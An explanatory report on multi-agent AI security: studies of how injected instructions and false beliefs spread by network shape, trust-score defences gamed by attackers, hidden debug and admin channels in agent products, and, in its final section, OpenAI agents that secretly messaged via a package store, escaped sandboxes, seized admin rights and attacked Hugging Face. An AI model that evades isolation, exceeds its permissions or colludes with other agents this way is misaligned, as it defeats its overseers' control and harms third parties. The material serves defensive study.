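The rule sometimes chose long routes. In the mesh, it chose a route with five intermediaries, although the shortest had only two. Harmful orders succeeded 48% of the time on the chosen routes and 20% on the shortest, apparently because agents along the longer route reinforced each other over several rounds. The number of steps between an exposed agent and a privileged one is therefore an unreliable measure of safety.

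#### Two finished applications

Liang and colleagues also attacked two popular open-source applications, GPT-Researcher (eight agents) and TradingAgents (twelve agents), and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios. This 85% success rate isn't comparable with the earlier rates because they could revise the planted text up to ten times per scenario.

In two of the three failures, the harmful content ended up in a saved file that no agent read again while the system was running. In the third, the channel carried almost nothing but numbers, such as share prices, leaving no room for an instruction. A link that accepts only numbers still appears as an arrow in the diagram, but it carries much less than one that accepts free text.

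### False beliefs

In those experiments, an attacker tried to get agents to follow an instruction. An attacker can also spread a false claim that agents then act on in good faith. In the invoice office, "Prepare a transfer to this account" is an instruction, while "This supplier has changed banks" is a claim that the records agent might be able to contradict.

Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of damage by having faulty agents introduce errors into shared work in systems with different structures. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared wirings more directly in *NetSafe*, connecting six GPT-4o-mini agents as a chain, ring, tree, star or complete mesh. One agent gave wrong answers with plausible reasons. Over ten rounds, the other five read their neighbours' answers and revised their own.

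On simple factual statements, the accuracy of the five honest agents fell from 95% to 67% in the star and from 93% to 84% in the chain. On common-sense questions, the star again came last and the chain first. On mathematical problems, the mesh did best and the tree worst, but they differed by less than three percentage points. That difference is about as large as the random variation between runs, if the reported variances refer to accuracy on a 0-to-1 scale. Agents can also redo a calculation themselves, which may make them rely less on their neighbours.

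The paper's abstract attributes the damage to high connectivity. The paper's results don't really support this, because the complete mesh has three times as many links as the star and did better on all three sets of questions. Having a hub seems to have done more harm than having many links. In an earlier version, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also concluded that networks are safer when their agents are further from the attacker on average, which fits the chain but not the mesh, where every agent is one step from the attacker.

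The kind of content also mattered. When the bad agent spread prejudice or dangerous information instead of factual errors, the others tended to resist it collectively. Safety training gives agents a reason to reject content such as slurs, but it doesn't help them verify factual claims, such as whether a supplier has changed banks.

A false belief can also spread without doing much damage. In *Colosseum* (2026), several adversarial agents repeated the same false claim to agents arranging meetings, for example that a colleague was away all week. In most of the networks tested, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries, but the overall schedule suffered less. When each adversary lied about a different colleague, fewer agents believed the lies but the schedule got worse.

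#### An equation for stubborn neighbours

Social scientists have long studied groups in which some members never change their minds. *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (2009) modelled people who meet in pairs and adopt the average of their two views, along with a few "forceful" people who influence others without changing their own views. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applied a related equation, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, to language models.

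Let xᵢ(t) be agent i's belief in round t, expressed as probabilities over the possible answers, and let sᵢ be its belief before the discussion. Then

xᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) αᵢ xᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The first term pulls the agent back to its original view, and γ measures how strongly. The second keeps it near its current view, and α sets how strongly. The third pulls it towards its neighbours, each weighted by the attention w it receives. An agent's weights add up to 1, so giving more attention to one neighbour leaves less for the others.

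If honest agents have no attachment to their original views (γ = 0) and one attacker never changes its view, all the agents connected to the attacker eventually adopt that view. The wiring affects only how long this takes. If honest agents keep some attachment, the group settles on a weighted mix of everyone's original views, and the wiring helps determine how much weight the attacker's view gets.

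That share depends on a quantity ψ, between 0 and 1, which combines γ and α into a single measure of how far honest agents follow their neighbours. For N agents, when honest agents give the attacker attention w, Abedini and colleagues derive these shares:

| Attacker's position | Share of the final outcome | With N = 6, ψ = 0.5, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 1/N + (N − 1)ψ/N | 58% |
| Anywhere in a mesh | 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / [N(1 − ψ(1 − w))] | 31% |
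| Edge of a star | 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / [N(1 − ψ²(1 − w))] | 23% |

The hub's formula doesn't contain w because the agents at the edge receive messages only from the hub. If agents divide their attention equally, the attacker's share shrinks towards zero in the mesh and at the edge of the star as the system grows, but it never falls below ψ at the hub.

#### How well the equation fits

Abedini and colleagues tested this with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on multiple-choice questions about common sense and about which software tool to use. The attacker received a wrong answer and had to defend it for ten rounds. An attack counted as successful when an honest agent abandoned a correct answer on a question that the whole group got right without an attacker.

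With six agents, an attacker at the hub succeeded in 65% of cases, one in a mesh in 33%, and one at the edge of a star in 24%. This is the order that the equation gives. (The percentages are also close to those in the table above, but that is partly luck, since I chose ψ for illustration and the two measure different things.)

The equation also accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' reported beliefs over ten rounds, depending on the model and the questions. When fitted only to rounds up to the seventh, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. The agents were not given the equation and argued in ordinary language. However, the debates were short and had one right answer, and the prompts specified how agreeable or persuasive the agents should be, so the equation may fit less closely in everyday work.

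#### Adjusting trust

The equation implies three ways to weaken an attacker: add honest agents, make them more stubborn, or reduce the attention they give the attacker. Going from four agents to eight generally helped, though least against an attacker at the hub. In Yu and colleagues' star network, however, accuracy fell from 75% to 71% as they added honest agents. The formula for the hub explains why the benefit might be small, but not why accuracy would fall. The drawback of stubbornness is that agents that ignore bad arguments tend to ignore good ones as well.

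Abedini and colleagues therefore concentrated on attention. In the defence they tested, the system's owner slips in questions with known answers, scores each agent on them, and tells the others how much to trust it. They tried freezing the scores after ten warm-up questions and, separately, continuing to update them on a random fifth of the later questions. A "prepared" attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly to earn trust and starts lying later. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

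| Model | No defence | Fixed trust | Fixed trust, prepared attacker | Updated trust, prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed trust scores worked well against a naive attacker but backfired badly against a prepared one. The honest agents were told to follow trusted agents over the majority, so an attacker with a high score gained much of the influence of a hub even though the links hadn't changed. Updating the scores undid most of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. The method also requires questions that have known answers and look like the real work, which are easy to write for a quiz but much harder for an office that handles unfamiliar invoices.

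### Chain, star, tree and mesh compared

The two studies that tested the same five arrangements agree more than their different subjects would suggest. Yu and colleagues studied false beliefs, and the table shows the accuracy of honest agents after ten rounds, so higher is safer. Liang and colleagues studied harmful instructions, and the table shows their average success rate, so lower is safer.

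| Arrangement | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on common sense | Accuracy on mathematics | Harmful orders carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84% | 65% | 84% | 49% |
| Mesh | 80% | 58% | 86% | 48% |
| Ring | 78% | 61% | 84% | 53% |
| Tree | 75% | 57% | 83% | 57% |
| Star | 67% | 54% | 85% | 61% |

The star did worst and the tree second worst on everything except the mathematics questions. This doesn't fit well with the epidemic model, in which the mesh should be the most dangerous because it has the most contacts. It also seems to contradict Lee and Tiwari, whose attack worked better when agents could read more of each other's messages.

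Much of the disagreement arises because healthy neighbours can hinder a false belief but not a self-copying instruction. The instruction needs to work only once. If an agent has one infected neighbour and three healthy ones, the healthy ones don't make the infected one's message less likely to succeed, and every extra link gives the attacker another chance. A false belief has to compete with what the other neighbours say, and in a mesh, three honest agents can all reach the same agent and outvote a dishonest one. Dense wiring can therefore speed the spread of instructions and slow the spread of errors in the same system.

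This doesn't fully explain why the mesh also did well against instructions in the experiments by Liang and colleagues. They suggest that repeated rewording by several agents weakened the instruction. Their mesh was incomplete, and the shortest route from the exposed agent to the privileged one still passed through two others. In a complete mesh, the exposed agent could message the privileged one directly, with no agent in between to reword the instruction, so the 48% is not evidence that a direct link is safe.

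Abedini and colleagues found the star the most dangerous arrangement when the attacker was at the hub and the safest when the attacker was at the edge. If the attacker were equally likely to be any of the six agents, attacks would succeed 31% of the time on average, almost the same as the mesh's 33%. A star is therefore a good choice for containing false beliefs only if its hub is harder to compromise than the other agents.

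An honest hub protects less well against instructions than against false claims. It can weigh a false claim from an agent at the edge against what the others report, but if that agent passes on something that looks like a subtask, the hub may simply assign it. The attack by Liang and colleagues exploited this, and it spread best in the star and the tree, which both concentrate traffic in a few agents.

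A chain is weak in a different way because each agent hears from only one other. A single careful agent can stop a malicious instruction, but agents downstream of a careless one have no second source to check it against. If an instruction survives each step with probability 0.8, it survives four steps 41% of the time. The chain's good results come partly from such losses, and honest information can be lost in the same way.

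None of these experiments covers the full range of systems in use. Most had between four and twelve agents, and *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still rates research on risks from interacting agents as largely exploratory. The ranking of the five shapes could change with other models or tasks. The difference between instructions and beliefs has firmer support, because it follows from how each one spreads. In the invoice office, this difference means that the mail agent should have no direct link to the payments agent, but the payments agent should still be able to receive messages from the records agent when someone claims that a supplier has changed banks.

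## What are undocumented debug and admin channels, and how do they create gaps?

The experiments on chains, stars and meshes all began with a known set of links, but the operator of a working system may not know every link in it. In the invoice office, a contractor left a test connection open while installing the payments agent. The connection doesn't appear in the configuration file, yet any program that can reach it can send the agent commands.

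A debug or admin channel is undocumented if it works but is missing from the inventory that the people securing the system rely on. Many admin channels are well documented and well guarded. But a channel can appear in a vendor's published source code and still be undocumented for a customer who never read it.

### Where hidden channels come from

MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software insecure, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Two of its entries cover most hidden channels. *CWE-489*, active debug code, applies when a company releases a product with debugging code still switched on. *CWE-912*, hidden functionality, applies to functions that are undocumented, absent from the specification, and not available through any interface obvious to users or administrators.

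In MITRE's example of active debug code, a login page accepts an optional debug setting that turns off the password check. Developers commonly write shortcuts like this for their own tests and don't intend to ship them, so nobody considers them when designing or testing the product.

Test interfaces like this also appear in agent software. In AgenticSeek, an open-source agent program, the developers hard-coded debug mode into one server, which also accepted connections from any network. *CWE-489*, a list of published vulnerabilities on cve.yack.one, lists the flaw with a date of October 2026 and a severity of 9.2 out of 10. During a routine review, SRLabs, a security consultancy, found a large company's public AI assistant running with its web framework's debug mode on.

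Other hidden channels are old endpoints. An endpoint is an address where a server accepts a particular kind of request, and developers often keep old ones running so that existing programs don't break. The agent framework PraisonAI had an old endpoint, and another in OpenAI's package store contributed to the events of July 2026.

Some of these channels are management interfaces that ordinary traffic can reach. GCVE's *CVE-2026-6126* (2026) records an administrative endpoint without authentication in CowAgent, an assistant for chat apps. Vendors also build in access for their own support staff. MITRE lists hard-coded accounts among the shortcuts that lower support costs, and describes a device whose designer built in special access for analysing failures. Attackers who studied the device's code could find this access and use it before the start-up security checks finished.

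In agent systems, an undocumented channel can also be a hidden feature that starts an agent. A hidden function in older software usually does one fixed thing, but a caller who starts an agent can ask in plain language for anything the agent's tools allow.

It is hard to say how common this is. CWE-489, the class for active debug code, lists 104 vulnerabilities, but people who file reports often choose another class. For example, *CVE-2026-7022* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in SmythOS, a program for running agents. In this flaw, debug headers (extra fields sent with a web request) lead to improper authentication. The record classifies the flaw as an authentication problem, so someone who searched only for debug code would miss it.

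### Why a hidden channel defeats segmentation

Suppose the office has put the payments agent in its own segment. Every message to it must pass through a gateway, a program that can check, record or refuse messages, and the gateway accepts only transfer requests from the orchestrator.

The contractor's test connection is missing from the map. The administrator wrote the gateway's rules from a list of known links, so no rule covers this connection and nobody has routed it through the gateway. A message sent over it goes straight to the payments agent, even when the gateway is working perfectly.

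The connection also carries more authority than the link it bypasses. The orchestrator can only ask for a transfer. A tester needs to change the agent's instructions, call its tools directly and skip the approval step, so the test connection allows all of that. An intruder who finds it can raise the transfer limit without having to persuade the payments agent.

There is also little to keep the intruder out. A developer who builds a test connection for use on one machine often gives it no password, or one that the whole team shares. The payments agent then can't tell the contractor from the mail agent. With a shared password, investigators can't tell afterwards either. They may find the transfer in the bank statement but no record of the request, because the office keeps its logs at the gateway.

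Default deny helps when a hidden channel has its own port (a numbered entrance to a machine) behind a firewall, since nobody permitted the connection. But a debug header travels inside an ordinary web request, so a firewall that allows the request also allows the header. Traffic between two programs on the same computer may not pass through a firewall at all. In these cases the administrator has permitted a path for one purpose, and the software also accepts other input over it.

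### Cases in agent software

#### ServiceNow's "BodySnatcher" flaw

In October 2025 Aaron Costello, who also carried out the earlier test of ServiceNow's agent discovery, reported a more serious flaw that AppOmni calls BodySnatcher. An outsider could exploit it without having an account or waiting for an administrator to process a ticket, both of which the earlier attack required.

The flaw arose where ServiceNow connected new agents to an older chatbot. The chatbot works through fixed workflows called topics, and other programs, such as a company's Slack bot, can send it messages through a public interface. To let outside agents contact its own agents, ServiceNow built a new interface that required an account. The new interface converted each request into the chatbot's format and put it in the chatbot's queue. The chatbot's own interface sent messages to the same queue but didn't require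 an account.

ServiceNow's check on the older route was weak. The connections ServiceNow added for AI agents used the same secret for every customer, and it never changed. Anyone who had the secret could give an employee's e-mail address, and the platform would treat the rest of the conversation as coming from that employee, without asking for a second proof of identity.

Costello considers this impersonation a fairly small risk by itself, because an attacker could at most send a message to a human on the support desk and wouldn't receive the reply. A hidden topic for running AI agents made the impersonation dangerous. Customers who tried to open this topic in ServiceNow's design tool got a security error. The topic would run any active agent if the user had the necessary permissions, even if nobody had deployed the agent. According to AppOmni, people generally believed that an agent could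 run outside testing only after an administrator had deployed it to a suitable channel.

An administrator could therefore have reviewed every deployed agent and missed the one Costello used in the demonstration. It was one of the example agents that ServiceNow supplied to customers, and it could create records in any table. Costello used it to give himself an administrator's account. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked in the conversation that the attacker controlled.

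MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 and classes it as execution with unnecessary privileges. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October, a week after the report, and The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. That claim is hard to check, but the official record supports the central point that an outsider without an account could act as another user.

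As an immediate response, ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the powerful example agent. Neither step removes the hidden topic, and a customer may have built an equally powerful agent. AppOmni advises customers to require a second proof of identity when linking accounts and to switch off agents they don't use, because an active agent can be reachable even if nobody has deployed it.

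#### PraisonAI's legacy server

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for teams of agents, included an old server with authentication switched off in the code. Anyone who could reach the server could list the configured agents and start their workflow (Clark, 2026, *CVE-2026-44338*). The server ignored the caller's message and ran whatever the operator had set up, but an intruder could still run up the operator's bill with a model provider or trigger the workflow's side effects, such as sending messages or writing files. OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026) rates the severity at 7.3.

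The newer PraisonAI server accepts connections only from its own machine by default and can require a key. The old server remained available, and a sample configuration file made it listen on every network without authentication. An operator who copied the sample got no warning. With authentication off, a stranger's request looked the same as a legitimate one in the application's logs.

The advisory appeared on 11 May 2026. Clark's team at Sysdig, a cloud security company, runs decoy servers that record attacks. Within 3 hours and 44 minutes of the advisory, a scanner was requesting the exact vulnerable address from them. It made two passes of about 70 requests each, first trying addresses where many kinds of server expose files or admin pages, then ones typical of agent software. It requested the list of agents but never started a workflow. Clark interprets this as a check for vulnerable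 systems. His article's headline refers to rapid exploitation, but the activity his team recorded was closer to probing.

Version 4.6.34 fixed the bundled server, but PraisonAI could also generate servers for users. According to Rapid7, those generated servers still had authentication off by default until version 4.6.40. In June, GitLab's *GHSA-fq2m-6wqh-x44g* (2026) described another PraisonAI interface that ran agents without authentication. The researcher had confirmed the problem in version 4.6.48. The developers had apparently fixed individual servers without finding every way to start an agent.

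#### Developer tools on the same machine

Two flaws from 2025 concern channels that developers expected only local programs to use. Both involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

MCP Inspector is a tool for testing and debugging MCP servers. It has a client that the developer uses and a proxy that starts the server and passes commands to it. The proxy didn't check that its commands came from the client, so a malicious website the developer visited could use it to run programs on the developer's computer. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10, slightly above BodySnatcher. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, points out that an attacker could then move to other machines on the network.

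Anthropic fixed the tool in version 0.14.1, in June 2025. Tenable and Lumelsky's employer, Oligo Security, both say they reported the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits Rémy Marot of Tenable. Tenable counted over 38,000 downloads of the tool a week, so this debug channel was widely distributed, though downloads don't show how many people had it running.

The other flaw was in the extensions that connect code editors to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each extension ran a small server on the developer's machine so that the agent could exchange information with the editor. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains that the server accepted only local connections but didn't authenticate them. Browsers let a web page open this type of connection to a program on the visitor's machine, so a remote attacker could reach the server through a page the developer visited.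 Datadog's researchers confirmed that a web page could read a file this way.

The vulnerability had a severity score of 8.8. Datadog also lists code execution among the consequences, but the official description, reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2025-52882*, limits this to cases where the user had a certain type of document open and accepted a malicious prompt. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by requiring a token, which the extension stores in a local file and the agent presents when it connects. Anthropic also withdrew the vulnerable versions.

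A company mapping its agents would probably have left out a debugging proxy or an editor extension on somebody's laptop, even though neither was secret in the way ServiceNow's hidden topic was. Both could give a website access to a machine inside the company's network.

#### The dispute over Comet

Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that can operate web pages. In November 2025 SquareX, which sells browser security, claimed that two built-in extensions could use a little-known interface to run commands on the user's computer without asking permission. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* says that Comet doesn't list them among its installed extensions.

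SquareX acknowledges that an attacker would first have had to take over either the extensions or Perplexity's own web domain, because the interface responded only to those. For its demonstration, SquareX installed a fake extension on the computer by hand and then ran ransomware. Perplexity told the trade publication SecurityWeek that this was "fake security research" based on a contrived scenario, and that the only risk, if any, was that someone could trick users into loading malware by hand. It still blocked the method as a precaution, according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*.

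The companies also disagree about consent. Perplexity says users must agree to install local tools and confirm their commands, but SquareX says its researchers never received such a request. SquareX adds, in Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, that outside researchers reproduced the attack, but it doesn't name them.

Perplexity does accept that the interface exists, and says Comet uses it to run local tools. The case is therefore reasonable evidence of a powerful channel that users knew little about. It shouldn't count as a confirmed vulnerability like the other four, because the evidence that an attacker could have reached the channel in practice is weak.

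### Finding hidden channels

An operator can start by comparing the links on the map with the traffic on the network. In the invoice office, the star should produce traffic on eight links. If the network records show a ninth, somebody has to explain it. The comparison can also reveal declared links that have carried no traffic for months, which the office could probably remove.

The records should come from the network, since an application's log may omit a debug connection or, as with PraisonAI, record an intruder as a customer. The method still finds only channels that somebody uses. If a vendor's support staff connect once every 90 days, a month of records has a one-in-three chance of including a visit. A forgotten connection may carry no traffic until an attacker finds it.

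Port scanning doesn't have this problem, because the scanner tries each port and records which ones respond. The operator has to scan from inside every segment as well as from the internet, because a port that outsiders can't reach may be open to the mail agent. To find services that accept only local connections, the operator has to check on the machine itself.

Someone with access to the source code can look for the channel there. MITRE rates automated code analysis as highly effective against leftover debug code, but says that such tools find "some instances", so a clean result doesn't prove that no debug code remains. For hidden functionality, MITRE recommends running the product, recording which parts of the code are used, and closely inspecting the rest. This can uncover a support function that nobody remembers, but it would miss a debug function that the testers use themselves, because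 that code would show up as used.

Judging by how each channel worked, the methods would have done quite differently on the cases above:

| Channel | Comparing traffic with the map | Scanning ports | Analysing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI's legacy server | Only after somebody used it | Yes | Yes |
| SmythOS's debug headers | Only if the tool reads headers | No | Yes |
| Claude Code's editor extension | Only on the machine itself | Only on the machine itself | Yes, for Anthropic |
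| ServiceNow's hidden topic | No | No | Partly, for customers |

ServiceNow's customers had the fewest options. The topic received its messages through a permitted interface on ServiceNow's computers, and ServiceNow had blocked access to some of the code. Costello worked out what the topic did by reading its raw data and inferring the missing parts. Most customers wouldn't attempt that, so they depend on the vendor and outside researchers.

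Customers can still test how agents behave without seeing any code. They can list every active agent, including undeployed ones, and then try to start each from an account that shouldn't be able to. ServiceNow's management software flags agents unused for more than 90 days, so customers can begin with those. The list should also include samples and demonstrations. MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE-489*, has an entry for such interfaces left enabled on production systems. ServiceNow's example agent and PraisonAI's sample configuration both fit it.

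### Closing them

The most reliable fix is to remove the channel. MITRE advises developers to remove debug code before they deploy a product. This is safer than disabling the code with a setting, because the setting can have the wrong default, or an operator can turn it on during a fault and forget to turn it off. The build process can enforce removal by failing if a release contains debug code. Old endpoints also need a removal date, because otherwise their removal can be postponed indefinitely for programs that still depend on them.

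Deleting code from the product doesn't necessarily fix systems already in use. PraisonAI's users had copied sample files and generated their own servers, and Clark advises them to check existing installations as well as upgrade. He also recommends replacing any credentials mentioned in the agents' configuration file.

Operators can't remove every admin channel, because they need to configure and restart their agents. They should put the ones they keep on a separate management network that agents can't enter, as Rose and colleagues recommend for the components that control access. The channels also need their own credentials. If the payments agent's everyday password also opens its admin interface, an attacker who steals the password can use that interface too. Each installation should have a different secret, so that one leak doesn't expose every customer, and each administrator should have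 a personal account, so that operators can tell from the logs who did what.

Accepting only local connections is a sensible default, but it doesn't replace authentication, as the editor extension showed. This matters more with agents than with ordinary programs, because an agent that can run commands is a local program. An admin interface that accepts connections from any program on its own machine will also accept them from the agent it is supposed to control.

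After closing a channel, the operator should try to use it from every segment, and try again after each update. Without these tests, PraisonAI's users would have had good reason in May to think the problem was over.

#### Why documentation isn't enough

Documenting a channel does not close it. If the office's administrator discovers the contractor's connection and adds it to the inventory, the connection is no longer undocumented and may no longer meet MITRE's definition of hidden functionality, but an intruder can use it exactly as before. The administrator can now write a rule for the connection, but someone still has to do so.

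For the device with special access for failure analysis, MITRE asks the manufacturer to remove the features that attackers can reach, protect any it keeps with cryptographic authorisation, and document every interface. ServiceNow responded to Costello's earlier test with documentation alone, which helps only customers who read it and act on it.

Publishing details can also help attackers. A scanner was looking for PraisonAI's server within four hours of publication. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, since Costello found a topic that ServiceNow had hidden fairly thoroughly. But a vendor should have the fix ready when it publishes, and an operator who learns of an open channel has only hours to close it.

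### Emergency access

Operators can reasonably argue that they need a way around the normal controls. If the orchestrator crashes while the payments agent is repeatedly sending the same transfer, someone has to stop the agent, but the usual way to do that runs through the orchestrator. A company that removes every bypass may be unable to intervene in such an emergency. People who expect this tend to keep a private bypass, which is how some undocumented channels start.

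Meeting this need doesn't require a channel that is always open. "Break-glass access" is an emergency route that is documented, closed by default and hard to use unnoticed. In the office, an administrator might request access under their own name and give a reason, and a second person would approve it. The system would then issue a credential that works only on the management network and expires after two hours. Opening the route would alert the security team, and a log that neither the administrator nor the agents can alter would record every command. Afterwards, someone would review the log and confirm that the credential no longer works.

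If the office had four emergencies a year, the route would be open for eight hours out of 8,760, or about 0.1% of the time. That figure holds only if a program enforces the expiry. A short window also wouldn't deter an attacker who could open the route at will, so the approval has to come through a channel that the person or agent asking doesn't control. BodySnatcher shows what can happen when the requester does control that channel.

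An emergency route must not depend on the part that has failed. If the approval system runs on the same servers as the orchestrator, one fault can disable both. Some organisations keep a sealed credential offline for emergencies. It doesn't expire automatically, so they need to change it after each use. They also need to test it from time to time, because an untested route may not work.

It also helps to separate the command that stops an agent from the commands that control it. Most emergencies begin with the need to stop something, and a command that can only pause the payments agent is much less dangerous than one that can change its instructions. An attacker who gets hold of the pause command can delay the company's payments but can't redirect them. The office could let the staff on duty pause the agent without a second person's approval and keep the slower procedure for everything else.

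## How did OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated come to communicate in 2026?

People built the hidden channels described in the previous section, such as the contractor's test connection and ServiceNow's hidden topic. Agents can also create a channel themselves by leaving text in a service they use for something else. The best-documented case comes from OpenAI, which ran agents in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) in the spring and summer of 2026. Most of them were supposed to work alone, but by July about 1,200 were exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

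Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote a technical account of its own investigation, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) deals mainly with the week of the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices.

### One package store for the sandboxes

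Agents in training and testing often need software packages, such as a library for reading spreadsheets. Letting sandboxes download packages directly from the internet would have given each one a way out, so OpenAI ran its own package store using JFrog's Artifactory. When a sandbox requested a package, the store fetched it from outside. Many of the sandboxes shared a single login to the store, by design.

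These agents could all write to the store and read from it, so it connected them even though the intended design had no connections between them. The common folder connects the agents in the invoice office in the same way, except that the office's designer wanted them to share notes. With 1,200 agents, the store created 1,200 × 1,199 one-way connections, or about 1.4 million.

The store also connected agents that never ran at the same time. A note stays in the store after the agent that wrote it has finished, so an agent in one experiment can influence an agent that starts weeks later in another.

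METR understands that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to isolate its users' activity or prevent them from communicating. Agents could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages. They didn't have to exploit a software flaw, so patching every flaw would have left the channel open.

### May and June: from a note to control of the store

Agents first wrote a file of their own to the store on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note asking any agent that found the file to upload it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion to the technical report, quotes the agent's reasoning, in which it seems to doubt that this would work. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began to write their own. By 17 June, agents were also coordinating on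 a second copy of the store.

The agents were no longer separated from each other, but their sandboxes were still supposed to be cut off from the internet. By 26 May, agents had got around that restriction too. The store had internet access so that it could fetch packages, and agents used a flaw in it to send requests through it to other addresses. They worked out how to do this partly from information in the notes. At about this time, an internal OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

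In June, the agents moved from task traffic to control traffic while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. On 26 June, agents found a previously unknown flaw in an old endpoint for renewing credentials and used it to turn the shared login into administrator rights. Any sandbox with that login could therefore have gained control of the store. The agents created their own accounts and later installed add-ons that ran commands on the store.

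On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged that something in the research environment was scanning for open ports. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, which was a failure of judgement rather than of monitoring. The run continued until the agents' traffic overloaded the store late on 4 July.

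### Why the rebuild didn't end the communication

On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and the add-ons. They took the store offline and had a rebuilt copy running early on 6 July. (The timeline in OpenAI's companion post dates the rebuild to 8 July, but the technical report and METR both date it to 6 July.) Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store, and by that evening they were leaving each other messages in it.

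| Measure on 5–6 July | What it dealt with | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the store | The agents' accounts, add-ons and old messages | The sandboxes still shared a store |
| No shared login for new runs | Writing with that login, or turning it into administrator rights | Agents could create directories without logging in |
| A block on the vulnerable credential route | The flaw that agents had used in June | Other flaws, one of which gave agents administrator rights on 13 July |
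| Limits on the types of request | Some requests to outside addresses, which failed on 6 July | Another way of reaching outside addresses, which worked on 8 July |

The responders treated the incident as a break-in and closed the routes the agents had used to gain rights. They erased the message board only as a side effect of the rebuild. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response didn't know about the board or understand how much the communication mattered, even though a team had seen it in May and the 27 June responders had identified it.

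Despite these measures, an agent could still change something in the store that another agent could see. On the new board, an agent posted a message by creating a directory with the message as its name, and other agents read it by listing the directories. This didn't require a login, so withdrawing the shared login made no difference.

Blocking directory names probably wouldn't have been enough either, because agents could still have looked for other ways to write messages. METR found a board from about five hours earlier the same day that used a different part of the store, and agents also passed files to each other through outside services.

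The rebuild also couldn't change what the model had learned. The research model behind most of the July activity had been in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later found rare cases in which agents learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and training then reinforced the habit. An agent built on that model could still think of using such channels without having read the deleted notes.

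### The message board and the attack on Hugging Face

The main board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

The agents using the board were mostly stuck on their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

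Although every agent could message every other, a few became hubs. The agent that started the board handed its research to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. METR estimates that the newer agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Removing this agent might have slowed the group, but others took over as coordinators during the attack.

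On 9 July, two agents separately broke through the sandbox and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection as intended, but the agent got out through the package store instead.

The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July, agents used these credentials and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running commands there. After the first success, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents first ran code on a single worker, a program that processes datasets, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

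The two reports differ slightly on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report emphasises a search for solutions to the tasks, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. On either account, nobody had told them to carry out the attack.

Messages from other agents also weakened agents' restraint. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents refused, calling the activity unethical or outside their task. Models in Liu and colleagues' experiments were similarly divided over claims of approval.

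A large group of agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

### Containment

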